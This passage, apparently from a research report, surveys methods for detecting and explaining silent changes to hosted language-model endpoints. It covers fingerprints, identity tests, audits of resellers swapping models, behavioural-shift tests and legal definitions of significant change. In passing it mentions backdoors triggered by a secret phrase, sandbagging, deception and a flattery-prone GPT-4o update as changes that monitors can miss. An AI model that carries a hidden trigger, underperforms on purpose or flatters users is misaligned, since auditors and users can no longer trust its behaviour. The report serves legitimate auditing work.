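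For comparisons over time, the site calculates a divergence ratio, which is the distance between one host's fingerprints and the pooled fingerprints of all the others, divided by the median of these distances across hosts. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median host is. If every host switched to a new version on the same day, the ratios might barely change, but the alarms for individual endpoints should still go off.

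Moonshot's record shows only that its answers were steady. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* distinguishes stability from fidelity, which is how closely an endpoint matches the version served by the model's developer. A host that has used the same quantized weights since its first day could have perfect stability but poor fidelity.

### Endpoints that are never stable

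When nearly every check triggers an alarm, the alarms no longer help identify a particular change. If DeepInfra had replaced the model's weights in the middle of November, its record would have looked much the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* acknowledges that routing between different machines can make it hard to tell a change from permanent instability. For longer periods, it suggests dividing the number of alarms by the number of fingerprints. This ratio could help a customer choose a host, but it wouldn't show when an update happened.

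Shuffling whole fingerprints would work better for such endpoints. Stability Monitor shuffles individual replies, which treats the 800 replies from one busy hour as if they could equally well have come from a quiet one. A monitor could instead take five fingerprints at various times in one week and five in the next, then shuffle all ten into two random groups of five. The endpoint's usual variation would then appear within each group, and only a difference between the weeks would stand out. There are 252 ways to divide the fingerprints, so the p-value could be as low as 0.8%. The drawbacks are a delay of a week or more and the 8,000 requests needed for each comparison.

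### Gradual drift and the choice of prompts

A fixed baseline makes slow changes to an endpoint easier to detect. The field study of token probabilities compared each day's replies with those of the day before. If an endpoint's logprobs shifted by an average of 0.02 a day in the same direction, that comparison would always show a difference of about 0.02. A comparison with the first day would show a difference of 1.0 after 50 days.

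Replacing the baseline after each alarm loses some of this advantage. If a provider releases an update and later reverses it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the monitor will report two changes, although the endpoint has returned to its earlier state. Anyone relying on an assessment would want to keep the fingerprint from the assessment date and also compare new fingerprints with it.

A monitor can repeat fixed prompts after any number of changes and at any host. B3IT's border inputs are far more sensitive per request but may stop working after the model changes. A monitor could combine the two by running B3IT every hour and using the fixed prompts to take a full fingerprint after each alarm. Planned prompt sets for particular tasks would bring Stability Monitor's fingerprint closer to what a customer uses the model for.

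Any fixed set of measurements still involves a trade-off, because a narrow measure is sensitive to the change its designer expected, while a broad one can miss small changes of any kind. Zhou and colleagues instead let the monitor learn what to look for. Before each new observation, it uses the earlier ones to estimate what has changed and bets on that estimate, so the evidence grows quickly once the estimate is right.

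They tested this at the University of California, San Francisco, on an AI scribe, software that drafts doctors' clinical notes. Using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update, the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with fixed measures. One adaptive monitor used a language model to propose possible changes in plain words. It found that after the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary text. The hospital could run this test because it had the drafts and the doctors' edits. An outside monitor usually has only the answers to its own prompts, but it could apply the same betting method to those answers.

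## Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that an endpoint's answers have shifted, but a new chip and a new model can both cause that. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitoring to trigger a closer investigation, which could start from the traces that each cause would probably leave:

| Possible cause | What an outsider might see | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A large shift towards the answers of a different known model | A match with that model at a trusted host |
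| New weights for the same model | A shift at every host that installs the update | An announcement, or a match with newly published weights |
| Lower precision | A small shift at one host | A match with a quantized copy that the auditor runs |
| New system prompt | A change in tone, length or refusals, perhaps in only one product | Unchanged answers from the same model without the prompt |
| New software or hardware | A small shift at one host | Confirmation from the provider |

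These traces overlap, since rounding the weights to 8 bits and moving to a different chip can both shift many answers slightly at a single host. In their paper on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues mention a logprob method that identifies the hardware and software a given model runs on. It could help distinguish the two where a provider returns logprobs.

Comparing hosts also narrows the list of possible causes. If three companies host the same open-weight model and only one company's answers shift, that company probably changed something, since the published weights are the same as before. If all three companies' answers shift in the same week, they may have installed the same software update or moved to the same successor model.

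B3IT raised two alarms for DeepSeek-V3-0324, one at Hyperbolic and one at Atlas Cloud. On 23 January 2026 a third host, Together AI, recorded in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap, but the changelog entry covers only Together AI's service and does not confirm what changed at the others.

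### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can also compare the endpoint with a local copy. The test that Zhu and colleagues describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the endpoint, once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with a local copy of the model.
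2. Each answer gets a score for how unusual its tokens are. The local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
3. The auditor finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt, which gives a percentile.
4. A standard test checks whether the 100 percentiles are evenly spread.

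If the endpoint runs the genuine model, its answers are equally likely to land at any percentile. If 30 of the 100 answers landed in the top tenth, the endpoint would be writing things the genuine model seldom writes. The prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations, so a provider would have trouble recognizing the audit and treating it differently.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that never did better than its false-alarm rate would score about 0.05 on this scale:

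| Alteration | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Hidden system prompt that weakens the model's safeguards | 0.86 to 0.89 | Not tested | 0.89 |

The rank-based test easily detected the hidden prompts but mostly missed 8-bit quantization. So if logprob tracking raises an alarm and this test then finds no difference from the published weights, a drastic new system prompt is unlikely, but 8-bit weights and new hardware both remain possible.

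The test rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials on the commercial host Nebius and 99% on another, Novita. When Zhu and colleagues moved the same model to another type of chip in their own laboratory, the test rejected it in only 9% of trials. A change of chip alone is therefore a poor explanation for the hosts' results, though the test can't distinguish between the other possible causes.

The researchers did find the cause of a discrepancy for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face. The rank-based test rejected the endpoint in 19% of trials, while a version of Model Equality Testing that compares texts character by character rejected it every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the character-by-character test's rejection rate fell to 21%. They had to look at the texts to find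 the cause, because neither test's result would have pointed to a missing space.

### Identifying the model

Model identification means working out which known model an endpoint is serving. It should ignore most of the small differences that change detection is meant to catch, because GPT-4o is still GPT-4o at a higher temperature or with a new system prompt. A good identification method is therefore poor at detecting changes. It is useful after a change has been detected, when an investigator wants to know whether the provider has switched to another model.

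Asking the model its name is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) report that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3. They attribute such mistakes mainly to training on text written by other companies' models. Cai and colleagues asked several models identity questions 500 times each and got at most the name of the model family and its developer. Questions about size or precision produced correct answers less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA also made the method much less accurate.

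LLMmap still uses such questions, because a wrong answer can identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues built the tool for security testers who want to know which model an application runs on. They looked for queries whose answers vary between models but stay similar when one model's settings change. Their pool of about 50 included questions about the model's origins, dangerous requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. Dangerous requests work well because each model has its own way of refusing, and the system prompt hardly changes the wording. They then searched for the best combination and kept eight queries.

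Pasquini and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify which of 42 model versions an application uses from its answers to eight queries. The training data contained answers from each version under 75 configurations, which varied the temperature, the system prompt and whether the application added documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In tests on configurations not used in training, the network identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% of the time with three.

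It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused this model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version from another company. A security tester can tolerate that mistake, but it could be serious for someone relying on a fairness assessment, because fine-tuning can change how a model treats people without making it look like a different model.

The main version of LLMmap always picks one of its 42 candidate models, even if the endpoint runs something else. A second version stores a signature for each model and matches the endpoint to the nearest one, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was 91% accurate for models from its training set and 81% accurate for models added afterwards. A separate check for models with no stored signature was right about 82% of the time. After an alarm, the endpoint may be running a newly released model, and this check matters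 most in that case.

Identification methods are even worse at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish texts generated by four models from those generated by their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts per version. They tried two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier, and all 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on texts from different model families and about 80% on texts from larger and smaller models of one series. An identification test can therefore mistake a quantized model for the original.

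Cai and colleagues considered logprobs stronger evidence, but they warned that the same model can produce considerably different text on different installations, so a mismatch with a reference copy doesn't prove that the model was swapped or quantized.

### One-word answers

When asked for a random number, language models return some numbers more often than others, and the most common ones differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models thirty times for a number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53, while GPT-4o returned a mix of 42, 37 and 57.

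Bruckner used this habit to fingerprint models. He wrote ten tasks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They included picking a random letter, colour, animal or city, naming a favourite number and flipping a coin. He sent the 40 prompts to 165 models through OpenRouter, normally 30 times each at temperature 1. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

To compare two models, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

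JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

where *H*(*P*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Their entropies are 0 and 1. The average distribution has 42 at 75% and 37 at 25%, with an entropy of 0.81, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.31.

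Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and measured the distance between halves. The median was 0.140 for halves from the same model and 0.463 for halves from different models. He then tested how well a threshold on this distance could check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. The error rate rose to 10.6% with eight of the 40 prompts (about 120 requests) and to 23.3% with one prompt.

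These error rates are low enough for screening but not for judging a particular provider. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full test would catch about 46 of them and flag about 69 of the other 950, so about 60% of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. The experiment also paired advertised models with substitutes at random. A provider trying to save money would more likely substitute a smaller or quantized relative of the advertised model, which should be harder to detect.

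The fingerprint also varies with the host. Bruckner had enough data to compare 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and the median distance between their fingerprints was 0.227. When the reference came from a different host, the ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, but this overstates the result, because the typical distance between distinct models is 0.463, well above the 5% cutoff. His description does fit at least one pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, which had a distance of 0.716.

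The method can also suggest where a model came from. For 59.5% of models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% by chance. The most striking match was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its distance from an open-weight Qwen model was 0.141, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud. The match can't show whether the two endpoints ran identical weights, since a lightly fine-tuned Qwen might be just as close. Heavier training can hide a model's origin. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models descends from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

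Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because the word they answer with is not drawn directly from their first-token probabilities. His method therefore doesn't yet cover some of the systems that customers would most want to check.

### Audits of resold access

Identification has mainly been used to check resellers, or relays, which sell access to other companies' models through their own APIs. A reseller that charges for an expensive model can save money by sending requests to a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of these resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and another three were unusually far from the official model.

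Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy on medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. They treat such a gap as evidence that the service differs, but don't infer the cause from it. They suggest substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even that match as supporting evidence rather than proof. The study covered three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so it can't show how common substitution is in the market.

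*KBF* (2026) used questions at the edge of what a model knows to test 28 reseller endpoints and flagged seven. In controlled tests, its method had detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons is a small sample, because a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still pass all of them about one time in 20, and it would flag about five of 28 honest endpoints. The seven flagged endpoints are good candidates for further investigation, which is how the paper presents them.

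*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts similar to Bruckner's. An audit sends 250 requests that each ask the model to choose from a short list. It cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for each of the four models in the cost analysis. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it could also reject an endpoint that was serving the right model with different settings. For some models, a minor difference in settings was enough for a rejection. Miao and colleagues say that a black-box test alone can't show whether a discrepancy comes from another model, an added search tool or something else in the reseller's software.

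They can go further if they assume that the cause is substitution. Suppose the genuine model answers 42 to one prompt 80% of the time, a cheaper model does so 20% of the time, and the reseller's endpoint does so 65% of the time. If π is the share of requests going to the cheaper model, then

0.65 = 0.80(1 − π) + 0.20π

and π is 25%. Miao and colleagues estimate this share from all the prompts together, along with the identity of the cheaper model. In simulations the estimates improved as the number of requests grew. The difficulty is that a higher temperature could also have lowered 80% to 65%. An auditor can partly check for this, because a real mixture would have to fit every prompt with the same 25%, which a temperature change would do only by coincidence.

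*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a related difference. If an honest provider changes its settings, all of the endpoint's answers become somewhat more or less typical of the advertised model. When a reseller sends only some requests to a cheaper model, most answers look normal and a few look very unlikely. By focusing on those few, the method kept false alarms under control across honest providers with different settings and still detected low rates of substitution. It can therefore distinguish substitution from a change of settings, which most of the other tests can't, but it doesn't identify which setting an honest provider changed.

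### What the providers said

Monitors have also looked for explanations in changelogs and asked providers directly:

| Provider | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Together AI | Its changelog for 29 January 2026 records a redirect from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B |
| Parasail | Confirmed that it had switched hardware after a failure |
| Lambda | Said it could not share details |
| Nebius | Said it could not share details, and added that it makes changes regularly |
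| xAI | Did not reply |
| Fireworks | Did not reply |

In the clearest case, Together AI customers who requested a named version of a model with 7 billion weights began to receive answers from a different model, Ministral, with 14 billion. B3IT detected the change, and the changelog explained it. An outsider could also check the explanation by comparing the endpoint's new answers with Ministral's answers at another host.

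Parasail's explanation is harder to check. New hardware could have triggered Stability Monitor's alarm, but so could new hardware running a quantized model. Nothing suggests that Parasail quantized the model, but the fingerprints alone couldn't have ruled it out, so accepting the public explanation means trusting the company.

Chauvin and colleagues wrote to the other four providers in June and July 2025, before many of the 37 changes in their logprob study. A provider that didn't reply or refused to give details was not necessarily hiding a substitution, and the reply from Nebius suggests routine maintenance. Of the 45 suspected changes in the logprob and B3IT field studies, only the one at Together AI has a documented cause.

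Outside monitoring has so far helped auditors detect changes to an endpoint without relying on the company, but it has helped much less with explaining them. Identification tests can sometimes reveal a different model without the provider's help. Auditors still mostly need the provider to tell them about changes in quantization, hardware or software, unless it supplies cryptographic proof of which model ran. An alarm does let them ask about a specific endpoint and date, and if the changelog has no entry for that date, they know it may be incomplete.

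## When a detected change matters

An investigator can often show that an endpoint changed without learning what the provider did. People who rely on an assessment need to know whether the change was material, meaning large enough, in a respect the assessors measured, to call for a new assessment. They may not need to know the cause. A change can be material for one assessment and irrelevant to another. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 undermined any earlier finding about flattery, but a test of the model's French translations might have given the same result before and after.

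### Four combinations

A change is detectable if a monitor's test can tell it from the endpoint's ordinary variation. Detectable changes need not be material, and material changes need not be detectable:

| | Example | Result of relying on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and harmless | Chutes' tokenizer starts writing the same tokens differently | An unnecessary investigation |
| Detected and harmful | Heavy fine-tuning removes a model's safety training | A justified new assessment |
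| Missed and harmless | A provider fine-tunes a model with LoRA for one step on ordinary chats | No loss |
| Missed and harmful | A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase | People keep trusting an assessment that no longer holds |

Chauvin and colleagues did not test whether any of the 45 suspected changes in their two field studies affected safety or fairness, so their results don't show how many were worth investigating.

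A monitor can also miss a harmful change because it checks the wrong place, as an API monitor would have done during the Claude Code problems of spring 2026.

### Why distance is a poor measure of harm

It's tempting to treat a larger fingerprint distance as a more serious change, but the mathematics supports only a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a scoring program rates each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Let *P* and *Q* be the old and new distributions of complete answers to some set of prompts, and let TV be the total variation distance between them. Then

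|average harm under *Q* − average harm under *P*| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The distance between the old and new distributions of answers is the most that the average harm score can change, because only the probability that has moved between answers affects the average, and moving it from one answer to another changes the score by at most 1. The actual change can be much smaller. If a model starts opening its answers with "Sure" instead of "Yes", the distance can be 1, the maximum, even though the model is exactly as safe as before. A small distance can still matter, since a model that goes from complying with 1% of dangerous requests to 5% gives five times as many harmful answers, yet the distance on those requests might be only 0.04.

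The ceiling also applies only to the prompts the monitor sent. Logprob tracking sends the letter "x", so its results put no limit on how much the model's answers to questions about weapons could have changed. B3IT's distances are even harder to interpret, because the method selects prompts for which a tiny update produces a large shift.

A small update can affect a model's safety even if it was made for an unrelated purpose. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of ordinary language tasks, such as mathematics, translation and turning data into text. They then had each copy continue thousands of prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. Google's Perspective API scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.1 means that about 10% of readers would find the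 text toxic. Fine-tuning raised the average score, but the averages for all the versions compared stayed between roughly 0.07 and 0.11.

The researchers also fine-tuned a copy on "uncensored" data to make it refuse less often. To their surprise, the most toxic copy was one trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. This is less surprising given that the task-trained copies were each trained on about 16,400 examples, compared with about 1,600 for the uncensored copy, and that examples for detecting stereotypes presumably contain stereotypes. Still, an auditor who judged these updates by their stated purpose would have worried most about the uncensored copy. Richter and colleagues did not include quantized models, so their results don't show whether serving a model at lower precision has a similar effect.

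### Testing whether a behavior has shifted

Richter and colleagues' main contribution is a test that ignores most changes in a model and tracks one chosen behavior. They describe a regulator that has certified a model and can reach it only through an API. The regulator wants to know whether the deployed model still behaves like the certified one, give or take a tolerance ε that it chooses. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new distributions of behavior scores is at most ε. The test has five steps:

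1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and a program that scores the behavior from 0 to 1.
2. For each prompt, it scores one answer from the old model (*b*) and one from the new model (*b*′).
3. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The auditor then calculates

   *S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε)

   and multiplies the accumulated evidence by *S*.
4. If the evidence reaches 20, the auditor reports a shift, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.
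5. Otherwise, it trains φ on all the scores so far, so that φ separates old from new better, and goes on to the next prompt.

This is a betting test of the same kind as the e-values used for continuous monitoring, except that it divides the return on every bet by exp(ε). As a result, the bets can't make money on average if the behavior has shifted by no more than ε.

Suppose the program labels each answer as toxic or harmless, and an update raises the share of toxic answers from 5% to 10%. Let φ be 0.2 for a harmless answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. With no tolerance, *S* is 1.4 when only the new answer is toxic, 0.6 when only the old one is, and 1 otherwise. The evidence would typically reach 20 after about 330 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, which Richter and colleagues used in one experiment, it would take about 580. In practice it would take longer, because φ has to be learned.

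The paper reports four main experiments:

| Comparison | Tolerance | Prompts per test | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and ten versions with the safety training removed | None | Up to 2,000 | 48 per version | Almost 80% detection even for the versions closest to the original |
| Three unchanged models, each compared with itself | None | Up to 4,000 | 24 per model | False alarms below 5% |
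| Llama 3 8B and the five task-trained copies | 0.0038 to 0.076 | Up to 4,000 | 24 per setting | 100% detection at low tolerances, falling as the tolerance rose |
| Llama 3 8B and Aya 23, a multilingual model, on translation | 0.0072 | Up to 2,000 | 32 | Detection in nearly every run after 100 prompts |

With 24 repeats, a false-alarm rate below 5% means at most one false alarm per model. The proof is stronger evidence because it guarantees the rate for any sample size.

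The guarantee that the test will detect real changes is less secure. The paper presents the test as certain to eventually detect any shift larger than the tolerance ε, provided the network learns well enough. But in the example above, no network could learn well enough if ε were 0.01. The distance between the two distributions is at least 0.02, so the shift exceeds the tolerance. Yet even the best possible bet makes the evidence grow by only about 0.9% per prompt, less than the 1% fee. (The average payout is higher than that, but because payouts are multiplied together, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms, which is lower.) A shift moderately larger than the tolerance can therefore go undetected forever.

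Choosing ε means deciding how much change is acceptable, and Richter and colleagues suggest calibrating it against a change that the auditor already accepts. They obtained an ε of 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 with itself at different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. For translation, they compared simple prompts with prompts that included worked examples. The examples raised Llama 3's average score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. For some altered models, the estimated distance kept rising until the researchers had used the whole prompt collection, so a tolerance estimated from a few thousand answers suits only tests of about that size.

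The Aya result was also an improvement. The test measures only the size of a change, so an auditor has to look at the scores to see whether the behavior got better or worse.

The test compares answers from the old and new models. Outsiders can't query the old model once the provider has replaced it, so an outside auditor must have saved its answers beforehand. The auditor also needs a program that can score the behavior being tested. Such programs exist for toxicity and translation, but Richter and colleagues say that deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) may be hard to score from a prompt and an answer alone. They add that the test isn't designed to find backdoors.

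### Running the same benchmark again and again

A simpler approach is to repeat a standard benchmark and compare the scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of their paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so a test made of composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. The paper also counted code as a failure unless it ran exactly as the model returned it, and the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The model's behavior had changed, and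 the change mattered for software that ran the returned code directly, but the scores didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics or programming. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the two versions were publicly known to be different, so the comparison was not a test for silent changes.

Jacob Phillips built DailyBench in 2025 to monitor models continuously. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. It used a version of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a benchmark of broad capabilities. A fall in the score could have revealed a degraded model, but a model can become less safe or less fair without becoming less capable.

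Simpler public trackers are still running. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a service that sends the same prompts to the same endpoints every four hours and looks for differences between runs. According to that page, ordinary benchmarks typically run once per release, so they would miss a model that got worse at basic logic between Tuesday and Thursday. LLM Weather reports only that something changed, because it can't distinguish a new system prompt from new weights or hardware. If the assessment was about logic, a lower score on a logic question is still easier to act on than a larger distance between fingerprints.

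### Monitoring violations directly

Auditors can also check whether the current system still meets a requirement, without comparing it with the old model. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose treating audits as a statistical problem of monitoring a system for violations while it is in use. The requirement could be the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

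Suppose the recruitment firm shortlists 100 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women after reading the model's summaries. The ratio of the two rates is 0.76, below the limit of 0.8. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.95, so the firm can't yet tell whether its process breaks the rule or the low ratio is due to chance. This is why Vadlamani and colleagues want monitors to estimate the risk of a violation instead of just comparing a number with a limit.

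Direct monitoring would catch harmful changes that leave the fingerprint untouched, such as a new sentence in the firm's own system prompt. It could also detect problems that arise when the model stays the same but the applicants change. But it requires a precise rule. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that its false-positive rates differed by race, while the developer replied that the tool satisfied another definition of fairness. An auditor's verdict on COMPAS would have depended on which definition the auditor used. The paper argues that the problem is worse for safety, because researchers often rely on knowing unsafe behavior when they see it.

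Some rules concern the order of actions. For example, a company might require a person to approve each rejection letter before its AI agent sends it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes monitors that express such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. A small language model labels the events, and the monitor checks the labeled sequence against the formal rule. Small models used this way matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole sequence on their own. The leading models became less accurate as the relevant events got further apart and the number of rules grew.

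Checking real outputs by hand is expensive. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method summarized in *CENTRY* (2026), reduces the work by combining many automatic labels with a few human ones. *CENTRY* reports that the method can detect harmful shifts with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The basic idea is to use the human labels to correct for errors in the automatic ones. For example, a program might flag 3% of 10,000 answers. If people recheck 200 of those answers and flag 2 percentage points more than the program did on the same 200, the corrected estimate is 5%.

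Outsiders can use these methods only in part, because they can send prompts and score the replies but normally can't see real conversations or what happened to the applicants. Changes in rare harms are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harmful answer in 1,000 to two in 1,000, an auditor would need about 23,500 answers from before the change and as many from after it.

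### A cheap alarm followed by a targeted test

Fingerprints cost little to run but reveal little about harm, while tests of a particular behavior are informative but cost too much to repeat every hour. An obvious solution is to combine them. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar on a larger scale: continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as API behavior, reviews after major events, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

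For a single endpoint, the procedure could work like this:

1. On the day of the assessment, the assessor takes a fingerprint and saves several thousand answers to prompts about the assessed property.
2. A monitor repeats the fingerprint every hour.
3. After an alarm, the monitor repeats the fingerprint a few more times to rule out a passing disturbance.
4. If the alarm persists, an auditor sends the saved prompts again and tests whether the assessed property has shifted by more than the tolerance.
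5. If it has, the assessor carries out a new assessment. If it hasn't, the monitor takes a new fingerprint as its baseline and continues.

The saved answers from the first step should stay in use after a harmless alarm, because several updates that each stay within the tolerance can together exceed it.

DailyBench gives a rough idea of the savings. Five models tested four times a day make 20 runs, so each run cost about 25 cents. The yearly cost for one model then depends on how often the benchmark runs:

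| When the benchmark runs | Runs per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four times a day | 1,460 | $365 |
| After each alarm, at the average rate in the logprob study | 0.86 | $0.22 |
| After each alarm, at the rate in the B3IT study | 2.4 | $0.60 |
| After each alarm, if 1% of hourly checks raise a false one | 88 | $22 |
| After each alarm, on an endpoint that sets one off every four hours | 2,190 | $548 |

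B3IT's hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Adding the 22 cents would bring the total to about $2.42, roughly 150 times less than constant benchmarking. The hourly checks would account for most of that.

The saving depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the fingerprint detects harmful changes. If it detects 70% of material changes and the targeted test recognizes 80% of those, the procedure finds only 56% of material changes. A benchmark run four times a day might find some of the others. The rate of 0.86 also comes from a rule that reported only very large shifts. A more sensitive rule would catch more harmful changes but trigger more tests, and on an unstable endpoint the procedure could cost more than constant benchmarking.

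The other assumption is that one 25-cent run is enough to tell whether a change matters. Richter and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of answers to detect a modest shift in toxicity. At GPT-4.1's launch prices, generating 4,000 answers of 100 tokens each would cost about $3.20, plus a little for the prompts. At 0.86 alarms a year, one such test per alarm would cost the auditor about $2.75 a year, plus a one-time $3.20 for the saved answers. A new assessment by human experts would cost far more, so the largest saving may come from avoiding unnecessary ones.

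### How the law defines a significant change

Regulators have to decide which updates require a company to do something, and they have mostly relied on adjectives instead of numbers. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide for companies that must comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and the large-scale dangers they pose, which the Act calls systemic risks. Under the Code, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

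1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about than with a "safe reference model".
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

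Lower scores count as safer here because the Code concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The second condition allows minor increases in ability if they don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have undergone a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the company must know enough about the model's design and safeguards.

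This status reduces outside scrutiny, because a company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for a similarly safe model. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of a model together, demonstrates the safety of the largest and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. The clause could also cover updates, because the Code's glossary, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifies that "model" means a single version when the Code compares models.

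A separate part of the Code covers changes to models already on the market. The company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". Examples include material changes in how people use the model, or in its abilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If a company deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

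The Code also has a two-stage procedure, but the company runs it. The company defines trigger points in advance, runs lighter evaluations at those points, which can be automated, and expands the assessment if the results call for it. An outside fingerprint could add a trigger that the company doesn't control, but an alarm alone would probably not count as reasonable grounds, because it doesn't show that the model's abilities or tendencies have changed. A failed test of a relevant behavior would be much stronger evidence.

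According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report is due before or at the same time as the release (Mayer Brown, 2025). The phrase doesn't specify how much modification is substantial, or whether to measure it by the amount of training, the change in behavior or the change in risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General make rules about the law's definitions. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

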